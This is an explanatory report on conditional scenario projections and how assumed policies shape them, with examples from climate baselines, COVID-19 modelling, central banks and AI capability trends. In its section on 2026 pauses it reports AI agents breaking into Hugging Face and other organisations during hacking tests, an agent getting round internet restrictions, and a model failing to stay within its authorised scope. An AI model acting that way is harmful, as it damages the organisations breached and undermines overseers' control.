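# Using conditional scenario projections when policies shape the scenario

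## What a conditional projection is and where policy enters it

A conditional projection states what would follow if a given set of assumptions held. Climate scientists estimate how much the planet would warm under a given path of emissions, epidemiologists estimate hospital admissions at a given rate of vaccination, and central bank staff estimate how a housing slump would affect growth. The assumptions together are the condition, which nearly always includes some policy, such as a carbon tax, a vaccination campaign or an interest rate. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask for similar projections of what AI systems could do, and what harm might result, under different rules.

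Emissions, infections and AI development depend on people's decisions. Some of those people will have read the projection before they decide, and others will change what they do because of the policy assumed in the projection. Weather forecasters have an easier task, because tomorrow's rain does not depend on how people respond to the forecast.

### Forecast, scenario, projection

Suppose a household wants to know its gas bill for January (all numbers here are invented). A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, all things considered, as in "The bill will be about £175." A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability, such as a cold month with everyone working from home and the thermostat at 20 degrees. "If the month is cold and the thermostat stays at 20, the bill will be £210" is a conditional projection. A mild January would not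 refute it, because the condition would not have been met.

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, make the same distinction between unconditional forecasts and conditional scenario projections. A projection may still include probabilities, but these usually describe how likely the outcomes are if the conditions hold, not how likely the conditions are. In *Prediction versus Projection* (2001), a guest editorial for the newsletter WeatherZine, the climate scientist Mike MacCracken wrote that a prediction describes an event that is likely whatever decision makers do, while a projection describes a possibility that their actions can normally influence.

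One can build a forecast out of conditional projections, at a price. Write $y$ for the outcome, $A_j$ for the conditions and $M$ for the model. If the conditions never overlap and between them cover every possibility, then

$$p(y \mid M) = \sum_j p(y \mid A_j, M)\, p(A_j \mid M).$$

Suppose the gas bill is £210 in a cold month and £160 in a mild one, and a cold month has a probability of 30%. The expected bill is 0.3 × 210 + 0.7 × 160 = £175. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, give the same formula for central bank scenarios, but the numbers attached to the scenarios are only weights unless one model produced all the projections and the conditions cover every possibility without overlap. Few sets of scenarios meet both requirements or are meant to. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has gathered projections from several modelling teams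 for public health agencies since December 2020. By Runge and colleagues' count, it designed none of its first 17 rounds to add up to a forecast.

The £175 also depends on the unstated assumption that the thermostat stays at 20 throughout. The 30% comes from weather records, but no record gives the chance that somebody in the house will turn the heating down. That chance belongs to volition, the part of the future that depends on choices people have not yet made.

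Even specialists use "projection", "forecast" and "scenario" inconsistently. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC (the United Nations body that reviews climate research), says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". Yet the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that some studies call their best guess a "scenario", and Foresight4Food's *Scenarios*, a guide for planners, groups forecasts and what-if analyses together as "reference scenarios". In two surveys of climate scientists reported in Bray's *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (2013), about 29% of respondents in 2008 and 28% in 2013 associated projections with probable developments, contrary to the official guidelines. In the 2013 survey, the newest researchers were the most likely to think that a scenario simulation yields a prediction. Roughly 35% of those with up to five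 years' experience thought so, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen. Bray does not give the number of respondents, so the split by experience deserves less trust than the overall figure, which barely changed between the surveys.

People need to distinguish projections from predictions while the condition is still open, because they need to know which part of the statement is an assumption and which part is a result. The climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. made a respectable case against the distinction in a comment under Bray's post. He argued that a projection is simply a "what if" prediction and that the separate word only adds confusion. Once the assumed emissions have occurred, he said, the projection is a prediction, and researchers can test it by running the model over past years. He is right that such a test is possible, but people use projections long before then.

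### Where policy sits

Policy can enter a projection in three ways. The analyst can hold it fixed in the background, as when the household's thermostat stays at 20 degrees while the analyst compares cold and mild months. The analyst can instead vary the policy to test its effect, by comparing 20 degrees with 18 in the same cold month. Or the analyst can let the policy react to conditions within the system, by including a family rule such as lowering the thermostat one degree whenever a day's gas costs more than £6.

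Climate baselines hold policy fixed. The baseline scenarios in IPCC (2014) assume no mitigation measures beyond those already in force, legislated or planned, and the glossary describes them as counterfactual constructions, not predictions. Deciding which policies to include in the baseline is harder than it looks, and the effects of all other policies are measured against it. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) also holds policy fixed. It keeps an institution's written rules as they are and raises the capability of AI in three steps: a system that assists a person, one that carries out a bounded task for a person to review, and one that acts on standing authority with little review. The first step at which the rules fail is the "breakpoint". Freezing the rules is reasonable there because the purpose is to find out how long the existing ones would last.

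The assumption that policy stays fixed is easier to miss in AI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), surveys estimates of when AI systems might do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Its analysis largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment and improvement persists, and it lists regulatory intervention among the things that could break that trajectory. The introduction states this openly, but someone who sees only a date quoted elsewhere will not know that the estimate assumes no regulation strong enough to change the trend.

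*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) is a clear example of a projection that varies policy on purpose. It projects the emissions of data centres in 2030 under current policies, under countries' climate pledges and under a path to net zero by 2050. The three cases share the same facilities, building plans and electricity demand, and differ only in emissions per unit of grid power, so any gap between them comes from policy's effect on the grid. For each place, the study multiplies the 2024 emissions per unit of grid power by the ratio of 2030 to 2024 grid emission intensity in a climate-economy model. Because the building plans are the same in every case, the projection leaves out the possibility that companies build less, or build elsewhere, when a stricter policy changes the price of power.

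A scenario used for comparison does not have to be plausible. In December 2020, the COVID-19 hub included a scenario with no vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Nobody expected this scenario to happen, but the modellers needed it as a baseline for estimating what vaccination would achieve.

Central banks offer the clearest case of policy that reacts to events. In December 2007, with the financial crisis under way, staff at the US Federal Reserve gave its rate-setting committee a baseline and seven alternative domestic scenarios. Adrian and colleagues report that in six of the seven, the central bank responds to events by an estimated Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and the state of the economy. Growth for 2008 was 1.3% in the baseline and −0.4% in the "credit crunch" scenario, and the −0.4%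 already includes the effect of any rate cuts the rule called for. In the remaining scenario, the staff replaced the rule with the interest-rate path that futures markets implied, and growth was 1.6%. The same briefing, built on one model, therefore treated policy as a response to events in six scenarios and as the thing being tested in the seventh, and a busy reader could easily miss the technical assumption that made the difference.

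The same policy can enter a projection as a decision or as an uncertainty. Runge and colleagues treat vaccination and distancing rules as decisions in the hub's first four rounds, when health agencies were still settling how hard to push them. By Round 5, in May 2021, the agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public would do, and the same factors became uncertainties. The classification also depends on who is using the projection, since a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the national health agency that issues it but an uncertainty for a hospital planning its beds. Runge and colleagues classified the rounds in hindsight, from public reports and internal notes, and admit that doing so at the time would have been easier. That is a good reason to record how a projection treats policy when making it.

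Confusion about where policy enters a projection leads to bad decisions. A committee member who thought the credit crunch figure of −0.4% assumed no policy action might judge it bearable and leave interest rates alone, and growth would then probably be even lower. The household makes the opposite mistake if it treats £210 as a forecast and sets the money aside, when everyone in the house knows they always turn the heating down after the first cold week.

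Comparisons between projections can also mislead when the projections rest on different assumptions about how people will respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst projects ten serious incidents of AI misuse a year under present rules and six under a new testing rule. The analyst assumes in the first projection that companies will tighten their safeguards after the first incidents, but in the second that they will do nothing beyond the test. Without that tightening, the projection under present rules would be fourteen, so the like-for-like effect of the new rule is a reduction of eight incidents, twice the published difference of four. Consistent assumptions do not guarantee a valid comparison either. Hendry and Pretis (2023) point out that users often read the gap between two scenario paths as the gap that would appear in reality, and that this inference needs further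 conditions even when the statistical model is correct.

### Reactions to the projection, reactions to the measure

Two distinct feedbacks can change the outcome. The first is reflexivity, where a projection changes the thing it projects. This happens if the household reads a projected bill of £210, turns the thermostat down and pays £185. The second is a response, where people act differently because a measure exists. If the family agrees on 18 degrees as a rule and someone plugs an electric heater into a cold bedroom, the gas bill falls and the electricity bill rises. That would have happened without any projection.

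Sarma and colleagues describe the first feedback in AI, where optimistic forecasts draw in money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or lead to complacency. They support this mostly with argument rather than measurement. Their best evidence comes from the chip industry, where Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress and became a target that companies planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true, when a warning prompts action that prevents the harm.

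An analyst can tell the feedbacks apart by asking what would happen if the projection were never published. The electric heater would still appear. Both feedbacks can also affect the same outcome. If a published projection shows that a coming rule will be expensive, companies may move abroad before any legislature has voted on it. The analyst then has to estimate how many would have moved anyway once the rule was in force, and how many moved because they read about it early.

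### Measures on developers, models and users

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI policy needs conditional projections because knowing that an event has a 20% chance tells a decision maker little about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend that forecasters instead ask how the trajectory would change under a specific investment or agreement. In this report, each such action is called a measure, meaning a rule, commitment or programme meant to change the outcome.

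Many proposed measures refer to training compute, open-weight models or frontier models. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because capability is hard to define in law, rule-makers may use training compute as a stand-in for it.

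Measures on developers bind the organisation. They include independent audits of a company's safety practices and a duty to protect model weights from theft. Measures on models apply to a particular system. They include tests for dangerous abilities before release and safeguards that make the system refuse certain requests. Measures on users govern access through identity checks or limits on what a customer may do with the service.

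The division matters for projection because it shows who can respond, and how. A developer facing an audit above some level of training compute can train a slightly smaller model. A user facing an identity check can borrow an account or go to another provider. People can also modify a model, and once its weights are public, they can strip out many safeguards and run it on their own machines, where no company checks anyone's identity. A projection of what identity checks would achieve therefore depends heavily on what it assumes about open-weight models. As with epidemics, whether a policy is a decision or an uncertainty depends on the audience. A start-up drawing up next year's budget has to treat a mandatory test before release as an uncertainty, even though it is a decision for the legislature debating it.

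### The order of work

The analyst first extrapolates only as far as the past is a guide, leaving open the choices people have yet to make. The analyst then fixes the baseline by writing down which policies it contains and whether they react to events. The next step is to check for reflexivity, meaning whether publishing the baseline would change it. This check comes before isolating the effect of a measure, because if publication shifts the baseline, the comparison mixes the effect of the measure with the effect of publication. The isolated effect assumes that people otherwise carry on as before, so the analyst also models how developers, users, rivals and governments would respond. The analyst then tests the measure in several scenarios, including ones in which the favoured assumptions fail. The last step, after events have unfolded, is to score the projection, starting with whether its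 condition ever held.

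## What human choice makes impossible to extrapolate

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that whatever drove it in the past will keep driving it. How safe that assumption is depends on why the future is uncertain. *Great Transition* (Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, 2002), an essay on the long-run prospects of world development, gives three reasons: ignorance, surprise and volition. More data helps a lot with ignorance but much less with surprise and volition.

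### Ignorance, surprise and volition

Ignorance is incomplete knowledge of a system's present state and of the forces acting on it. Raskin, Monks and colleagues (2005) point out in *Global Scenarios in Historical Perspective* that such ignorance would leave a range of possible futures even if the system followed fixed laws. A household that does not know how much heat leaks through its walls cannot predict exactly what heating will cost in a cold January. An energy survey or another winter of bills narrows the range of possible costs.

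Surprise arises in the system itself. According to *Great Transition*, precise information would still not make complex systems predictable, because they are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions and can branch at thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error $e_0$ in today's measurements doubles every two days, so that after $t$ days it is

$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/2}.$$

If the error doubles every two days, cutting the initial error to an eighth extends the useful forecast by six days. Better data helps a little, but each further two days requires halving the initial error again. At a threshold, better data may not help at all, because records from before it contain no examples of what happens beyond it.

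Volition is even harder to extrapolate. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, points out that people will make many of their choices in response to conditions that have not yet appeared. A family that has never seen gas prices double can only guess, when surveyed, what it would do. Past behaviour is some guide, since a household that has turned the heating down in each of seven winters will probably do so again. That record reduces the analyst's ignorance of the habit, but the family remains free to break it.

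The categories overlap. In a bank run, a financial system crosses a threshold because thousands of people decide to withdraw their money. Sorting the uncertainty is still useful because it helps the analyst decide whether to measure more, look for thresholds or write the choice down as a condition.

Raskin and Swart, in *Excluded futures* (2020), complain that official scenarios rarely do this. They argue that climate and energy assessments concentrate on futures that unfold gradually from present trends, partly because modellers calibrate their equations to the past and partly because governments prefer conventional futures. *Global Discontinuity* goes further and calls historical continuity "arguably the least plausible" of all futures. Yet it also praises scenario work that does not assign probabilities. "Least plausible" is itself a judgement about likelihood, though not a numerical one,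 and climate researchers had already argued over whether to give scenarios numerical probabilities.

### The dispute over scenario probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 paths for twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions, none of which included policies to limit climate change. The paths fell into four families, each with its own story about globalisation, growth and social priorities. The authors called the illustrative scenarios "equally sound" and declined to say how likely any of them was.

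Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, replied that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. The best argument on this side is that if experts don't judge how likely the scenarios are, the people using them will have to. A port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall, for example, has to weigh the high scenarios against the low ones somehow. Without expert judgements, its own staff will do this, and they will do it without the established techniques for controlling bias in subjective judgements, as the IPCC's *Probabilistic futures* (2007) summarises the argument.

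In 2001, Wigley and Raper estimated probabilities for future warming by giving every scenario equal weight. Equal weights depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future, so they aren't neutral. The IPCC report had six illustrative scenarios, three of them variants of a single family called A1, a world of fast growth and open markets. Weighting the six scenarios equally gives A1 half the probability, while weighting the four families equally gives it a quarter.

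Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, answered Schneider that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the likeliest. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, explained the reasoning that, because social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, experts who assign subjective probabilities to matters they are ignorant about hide the uncertainty behind a spurious expert opinion. Schneider disagreed, replying that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems that nobody can measure.

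*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) develops the case against consensus probabilities. It describes climate policy as a problem of deep uncertainty, in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to rank the results. Officials then tend to believe whichever expert distribution suits their existing priorities, and they mistake a number that summarises assumptions for a fact about the world. Lempert and his colleagues would still use probabilities to say, for instance, that one policy beats another if the climate is more likely than not to exceed a given sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Readers can then argue about whether that condition holds.

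Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks who will use the probability. A carbon tax, like a vaccination rule, is a decision for the minister who sets it but an uncertainty for the port authority, which has good reason to want a probability. Schneider was right that users like the port will weight the scenarios whether or not anyone helps them. Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that such a probability rests on a different kind of evidence from an estimate of how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, reached a similarly divided conclusion, that the usefulness of probabilities depends heavily on context but that behaviour people change in response to information is "largely intractable" for prediction.

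As a compromise, Van Vuuren and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the families of scenarios and estimated probabilities only within each one. Nobody can say much about economic growth over a century, but assuming rapid globalisation narrows the plausible range. They chose ranges for the uncertain inputs to fit each family's story, drew random values from them and ran an energy model 750 times. Without climate policy, modelled emissions over the century totalled between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon, with the spread due partly to the stories and partly to the inputs within them. The input ranges still rest on expert judgement, but the method keeps those guesses separate from the choices that define each story.

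In *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) derive probabilities for future climate policies from economists' estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions, then adjust for the persistent gap between what economists recommend and what governments do. The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on the behavior of past governments to predict that of future ones.

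### Four questions to ask of a trend

Raskin and colleagues consider a quantitative forecast legitimate only to the extent that the analyst can specify the state of the system, knows that the forces changing it will persist, and can represent those forces validly in mathematics. Human choice mainly makes it harder to know whether the forces will persist.

An outcome is easier to project when much of it is already physically in place. The people who will be 30 in 2040 have already been born, so a projection of their number needs assumptions only about deaths and migration. Existing power stations and chip factories similarly help with projections for a decade or so. They are a better guide to the level of output than to its growth, because existing factories will keep producing even if nobody builds another.

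How many people decide, and do they decide independently? If each of $n$ households turns its heating down with probability $p$, and any two of their decisions have correlation $\rho$, the share that does so has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}.$$

Large numbers make behaviour predictable only when people are not all reacting to the same thing. If $p = 0.5$ (the numbers are again invented), the standard deviation is 25 percentage points with four independent households and half a point with 10,000. But if all 10,000 watch the same news and $\rho$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16 points, and adding more households hardly reduces it.

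Decisions are harder to extrapolate when they are easy to reverse. A government that has half built a dam will probably finish it, but a company can cancel an advertising campaign in an afternoon, so last month's campaign is little help in predicting next month's.

When people aim at a trend, as chip makers did with Moore's law, they can keep it very regular for as long as they want it and can pay for it. The regularity then reflects their intentions, so even a long unbroken record can't be used to predict when they will change their minds.

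### AI task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used trends in AI, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The doubling time depends on the start date of the data. In the same publication it was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth leads to about 58 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, and about 275 hours if it is 89 days. That nearly fivefold gap comes from the choice of period alone, before any company or government changes course. Later figures fall in between. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How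 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which a model must succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), wrote of a doubling "roughly every four months".

The measurements also have limits. In March 2026 METR corrected its model and cut the values for recent systems by up to 20%. If the trend doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays it by less than six weeks. A more serious problem is that METR is running out of tasks long enough to test new systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, an uncertainty that longer tasks would reduce.

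The trend in AI time horizons depends on human choices, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Data centres and existing models keep the horizon, the length of task that AI systems can manage, from falling, but they do not make it double. Only a handful of companies train the leading models, and they watch one another closely and can stop a training run within days. It is less clear whether the trend is a target. Anthropic uses it to look ahead, writing that if it holds, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks, but citing a trend is weaker than planning to meet it. An analyst can reasonably extend the series by some months, provided the projection includes the condition "if the leading developers keep training at the recent pace".

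### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 that condition began to look doubtful. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for deployment. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

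A longer interruption may have followed. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had further safeguards in place. Three days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

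No curve fitted to the earlier data accounted for these decisions. Even afterwards, news reports differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

The effect of a pause on the trend depends on its length. If OpenAI's two weeks in August cost it two full weeks of progress, then at a doubling every four months its horizon would end up about 8% lower than otherwise, well within the size of METR's March correction. Six months would be another matter. The figures below are invented, though the starting point and the four-month doubling are close to the published ones. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months of growth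 it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

A value of 16 hours that doubles every four months reaches 128 hours (16 × 2³) after a year. If developers halt for six months, only six months of growth remain, and the value reaches about 45 hours (16 × 2^1.5). It also reaches about 45 hours if they never halt but the doubling time lengthens to eight months.

| Invented path | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
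|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 16 hours | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Six-month halt, then doubling every 4 months | 16 hours | 16 hours | 45 hours | 362 hours |
| Doubling every 8 months | 16 hours | 27 hours | 45 hours | 128 hours |

An analyst who sees only the 45 hours at the end of the year cannot tell whether companies stopped for six months or carried on more slowly, yet those two paths are almost a factor of three apart a year later. The analyst also cannot tell whether a slower pace was a choice, since harder technical problems would give the same number. Intermediate readings would help, but an outside observer may not get them. When a company withholds a finished model, the public series goes flat even if training continues. Nobody could reliably tell 45 hours from 128 with METR's current tasks.

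### Whether competition makes choices predictable

An economist might object that individual decisions matter less than this suggests. A company that stops development loses customers, researchers and investors to its rivals, so it will soon resume, whatever its managers prefer. The frontier also depends on the best model, so a halt at one company matters little if another carries on. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four leading developers has a 30% chance of halting for half a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four halt is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The analyst can then extend the trend without knowing what any particular board will decide.

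Several events of 2026 fit this reply. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge and would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI's August pause was short, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, just after news that OpenAI had shelved its own.

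The assumption of independence is much harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work in the same summer after similar accidents, and if one accident or one law would stop all four companies in the example, the chance of a general halt is 30% rather than 1%. Rivals can also try to change the conditions under which they compete. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, roughly as the economist would expect of at least one competitor.

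A few months of events are too few to settle how well competition predicts what companies will do, and the pauses covered only parts of their work. So far competition has been a fair guide to whether somebody would carry on, but a poor guide to which company would stop, when and for how long. A few lost months may not matter in a ten-year projection, but in a projection for next year, as the example shows, a six-month halt removes almost two-thirds of the expected result, so the analyst has to state the assumption about pauses in the condition.

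## Choosing which policies the baseline assumes

An analyst has to specify which government policies the baseline includes, as well as whether AI companies will pause. These policies may be laws already passed, laws only announced, or promises that governments may not keep. The choice of policies changes how valuable a new measure appears, even when everyone agrees on how well it works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country expects 100 serious incidents of AI misuse a year with no AI policy, 80 if it enforces its existing laws, and 50 if companies also keep every promise they have made. A proposed identity check for users would prevent 30% of the incidents in each case and cost £12 million a year.

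| Invented baseline | Incidents a year | Prevented | Remaining | Cost per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI policy | 100 | 30 | 70 | £400,000 |
| Existing laws enforced | 80 | 24 | 56 | £500,000 |
| Existing laws enforced and promises kept | 50 | 15 | 35 | £800,000 |

A minister willing to pay £600,000 per incident prevented would approve the check if the baseline were 100 or 80 and reject it if the baseline were 50. Supporters therefore have a reason to choose the baseline of 100 and opponents the baseline of 50, and both can do so without lying.

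The fixed 30% may overstate the check's effect. Incidents that still happen under strict rules may come from people who are good at evading rules. If the check stopped only 10% of those, it would prevent 5 of the 50 baseline incidents, not 15. The analyst should estimate the percentage separately for each baseline.

### What each baseline is for

Analysts mostly choose among five kinds of baseline, each of which answers a different question.

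| Policies in the baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No new policy, counted from before any existed | What would happen if nobody had ever acted on the problem? |
| Law as written | Where do the laws in force lead if governments add nothing? |
| Policy as likely to be carried out | Where are things heading, given what governments are preparing? |
| Pledges kept | Would the promises be enough if everyone kept them? |
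| A target, worked backwards | What would have to happen to reach the goal? |

For assessing a new measure, law as written is usually the best starting point, because readers can look up the laws. A port authority planning a sea wall is better served by assuming the policies likely to be carried out, because it needs to know what to expect. Climate and energy researchers have tried all five options, and their disputes show where each one causes problems.

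### Climate scenarios without climate policy

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions paths without climate policy. Governments had few climate policies then, so a future without new ones looked much like a future without any. The paths did include policies made for other reasons, such as rules against sulphur pollution.

Excluding climate policy from a story about society proved awkward. One of the four families, B1, described a world that invested heavily in clean technology and environmental protection, yet by design its governments took no new climate action. The families also differed in population, economic growth and technology all at once, so nobody could isolate the effect of a climate policy by comparing two of them.

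Researchers later separated assumptions about society from assumptions about climate policy. Five "shared socioeconomic pathways" describe how population, education, incomes and technology might develop without new climate policy. Separate "shared policy assumptions" specify how ambitious climate policy is, which instruments governments use and when each region joins in. A modeller can then run the same pathway with and without climate policy and attribute the difference in emissions to the policy. Some combinations of pathway and policy still make little sense, since countries that barely cooperate on anything else are unlikely to agree on a worldwide carbon price.

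The no-policy baseline has also become less useful with time. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, argues that this baseline made sense when governments had done little. It suggests that, now that governments have acted, ranges should be built on current policies, current aspirations and possible backsliding. Each generation of scenarios also switches from observed data to projections at a later date, from 2000 for the set built on the IPCC's 40 paths to 2023 for the newest. As that date moves later, the starting data inevitably include the effects of more past policy.

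### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas pathway that by 2100 adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with pre-industrial times. RealClimate traces it to 2007, when the IPCC wanted climate modellers to cover the range of scenarios already in the literature. The scenario builders had no time to start from scratch, so they picked a few pathways that spanned 99% of the published scenarios, with RCP8.5 at the high end. They gave those to the climate modellers and left the matching stories about society for later.

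RCP8.5 also included no climate policy, and such a future is commonly called "business as usual". Modellers may use the phrase to mean only that there is no climate policy, but most other people take it to mean the likely result of carrying on as we are. RCP8.5 fitted the modellers' meaning, but it was a poor guide to the likely result, even among futures with no climate policy, because it was chosen to mark the top of a range.

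In 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" pathway with no climate policies and that this "remains 100% accurate". The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. quotes the passage in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026). RCP8.5 does assume no climate policies, but many governments had them by 2021, so a world without them was no longer business as usual.

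The newest set of scenarios drops RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such high emissions "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. A projection is not wrong merely because the conditions it assumed did not occur. President Trump nevertheless posted that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

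Pielke denies that cheap renewables or climate policy made the high pathways implausible. If he is right, emissions may never have been heading that high, and measuring the effect of climate policy against RCP8.5 would credit it with preventing emissions that would not have happened. If Van Vuuren and colleagues are right, more of the reduction from RCP8.5 is real, though falling costs deserve part of the credit. Emissions data alone cannot settle this, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policies. Pielke goes too far when he says the retired scenarios "describe impossible futures", since Van Vuuren and colleagues called them implausible.

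Very high pathways may still be worth keeping for some purposes. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the modellers' own consortium, notes that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even under the new, lower top scenario, because the climate may prove more sensitive than expected. An engineer testing whether a flood barrier would survive 4°C of warming can therefore still learn from model runs that used RCP8.5, though those runs may reach 4°C too early. Strong warming is also easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model.

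RCP8.5 is still not a good baseline for a new measure, because using it would credit the measure with emission cuts that existing laws and cheap solar panels have already achieved. Pielke notes that the new top scenario's designers intend it for exploration, not as a reference.

### Law as written and policy in preparation

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has to distinguish more finely between policies. Its *World Energy Outlook*, most recently published in November 2026, includes two scenarios that project the effects of policies without aiming at a goal. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, that the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have legislated for or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into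 force. A third scenario starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

The warming and electricity figures below come from Down To Earth's *COP31*, and the emissions figures come from Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*. Both are press reports on the 2026 outlook.

| IEA scenario, 2026 | Electricity's share of final energy use, 2035 | Carbon dioxide a year by 2050 | Warming |
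|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 28% | about 38 billion tonnes | about 2.9°C by 2100 |
| Stated Policies | 29% | about 30 billion tonnes | about 2.5°C by 2100 |
| Net Zero by 2050 | 35% | net zero | peak of about 1.7°C, below 1.5°C by 2100 |

Evans reports that the outlook puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming, slightly below the Stated Policies figure in the table. The two policy scenarios barely differ on electricity in 2035, so an analyst studying that could use either as the baseline. By 2050 their emissions differ by 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the choice matters a great deal.

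Even when a baseline assumes the "law as written", the analyst has to decide what happens after a law's end date or target year, which many laws have. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japan's fuel standards for new cars. In both the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios, new cars meet the 2030 target of about 4 litres per 100 kilometres, down from 5 in 2016. After that, the figure stays at about 4 under Current Policies but improves to about 3 by 2050 under Stated Policies. Under a strictly literal reading, a law with an end date would lapse, so even the IEA's most cautious scenario includes a guess about what governments will do.

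Stated Policies requires more judgement because the IEA assesses whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow each policy intention to become reality, rather than assuming that all of them will. This makes the scenario more useful for planning but harder to check. If a government later builds half the power lines it planned, a reader cannot easily tell whether the scenario's condition held, because that condition was partly a judgement about how much the government would build.

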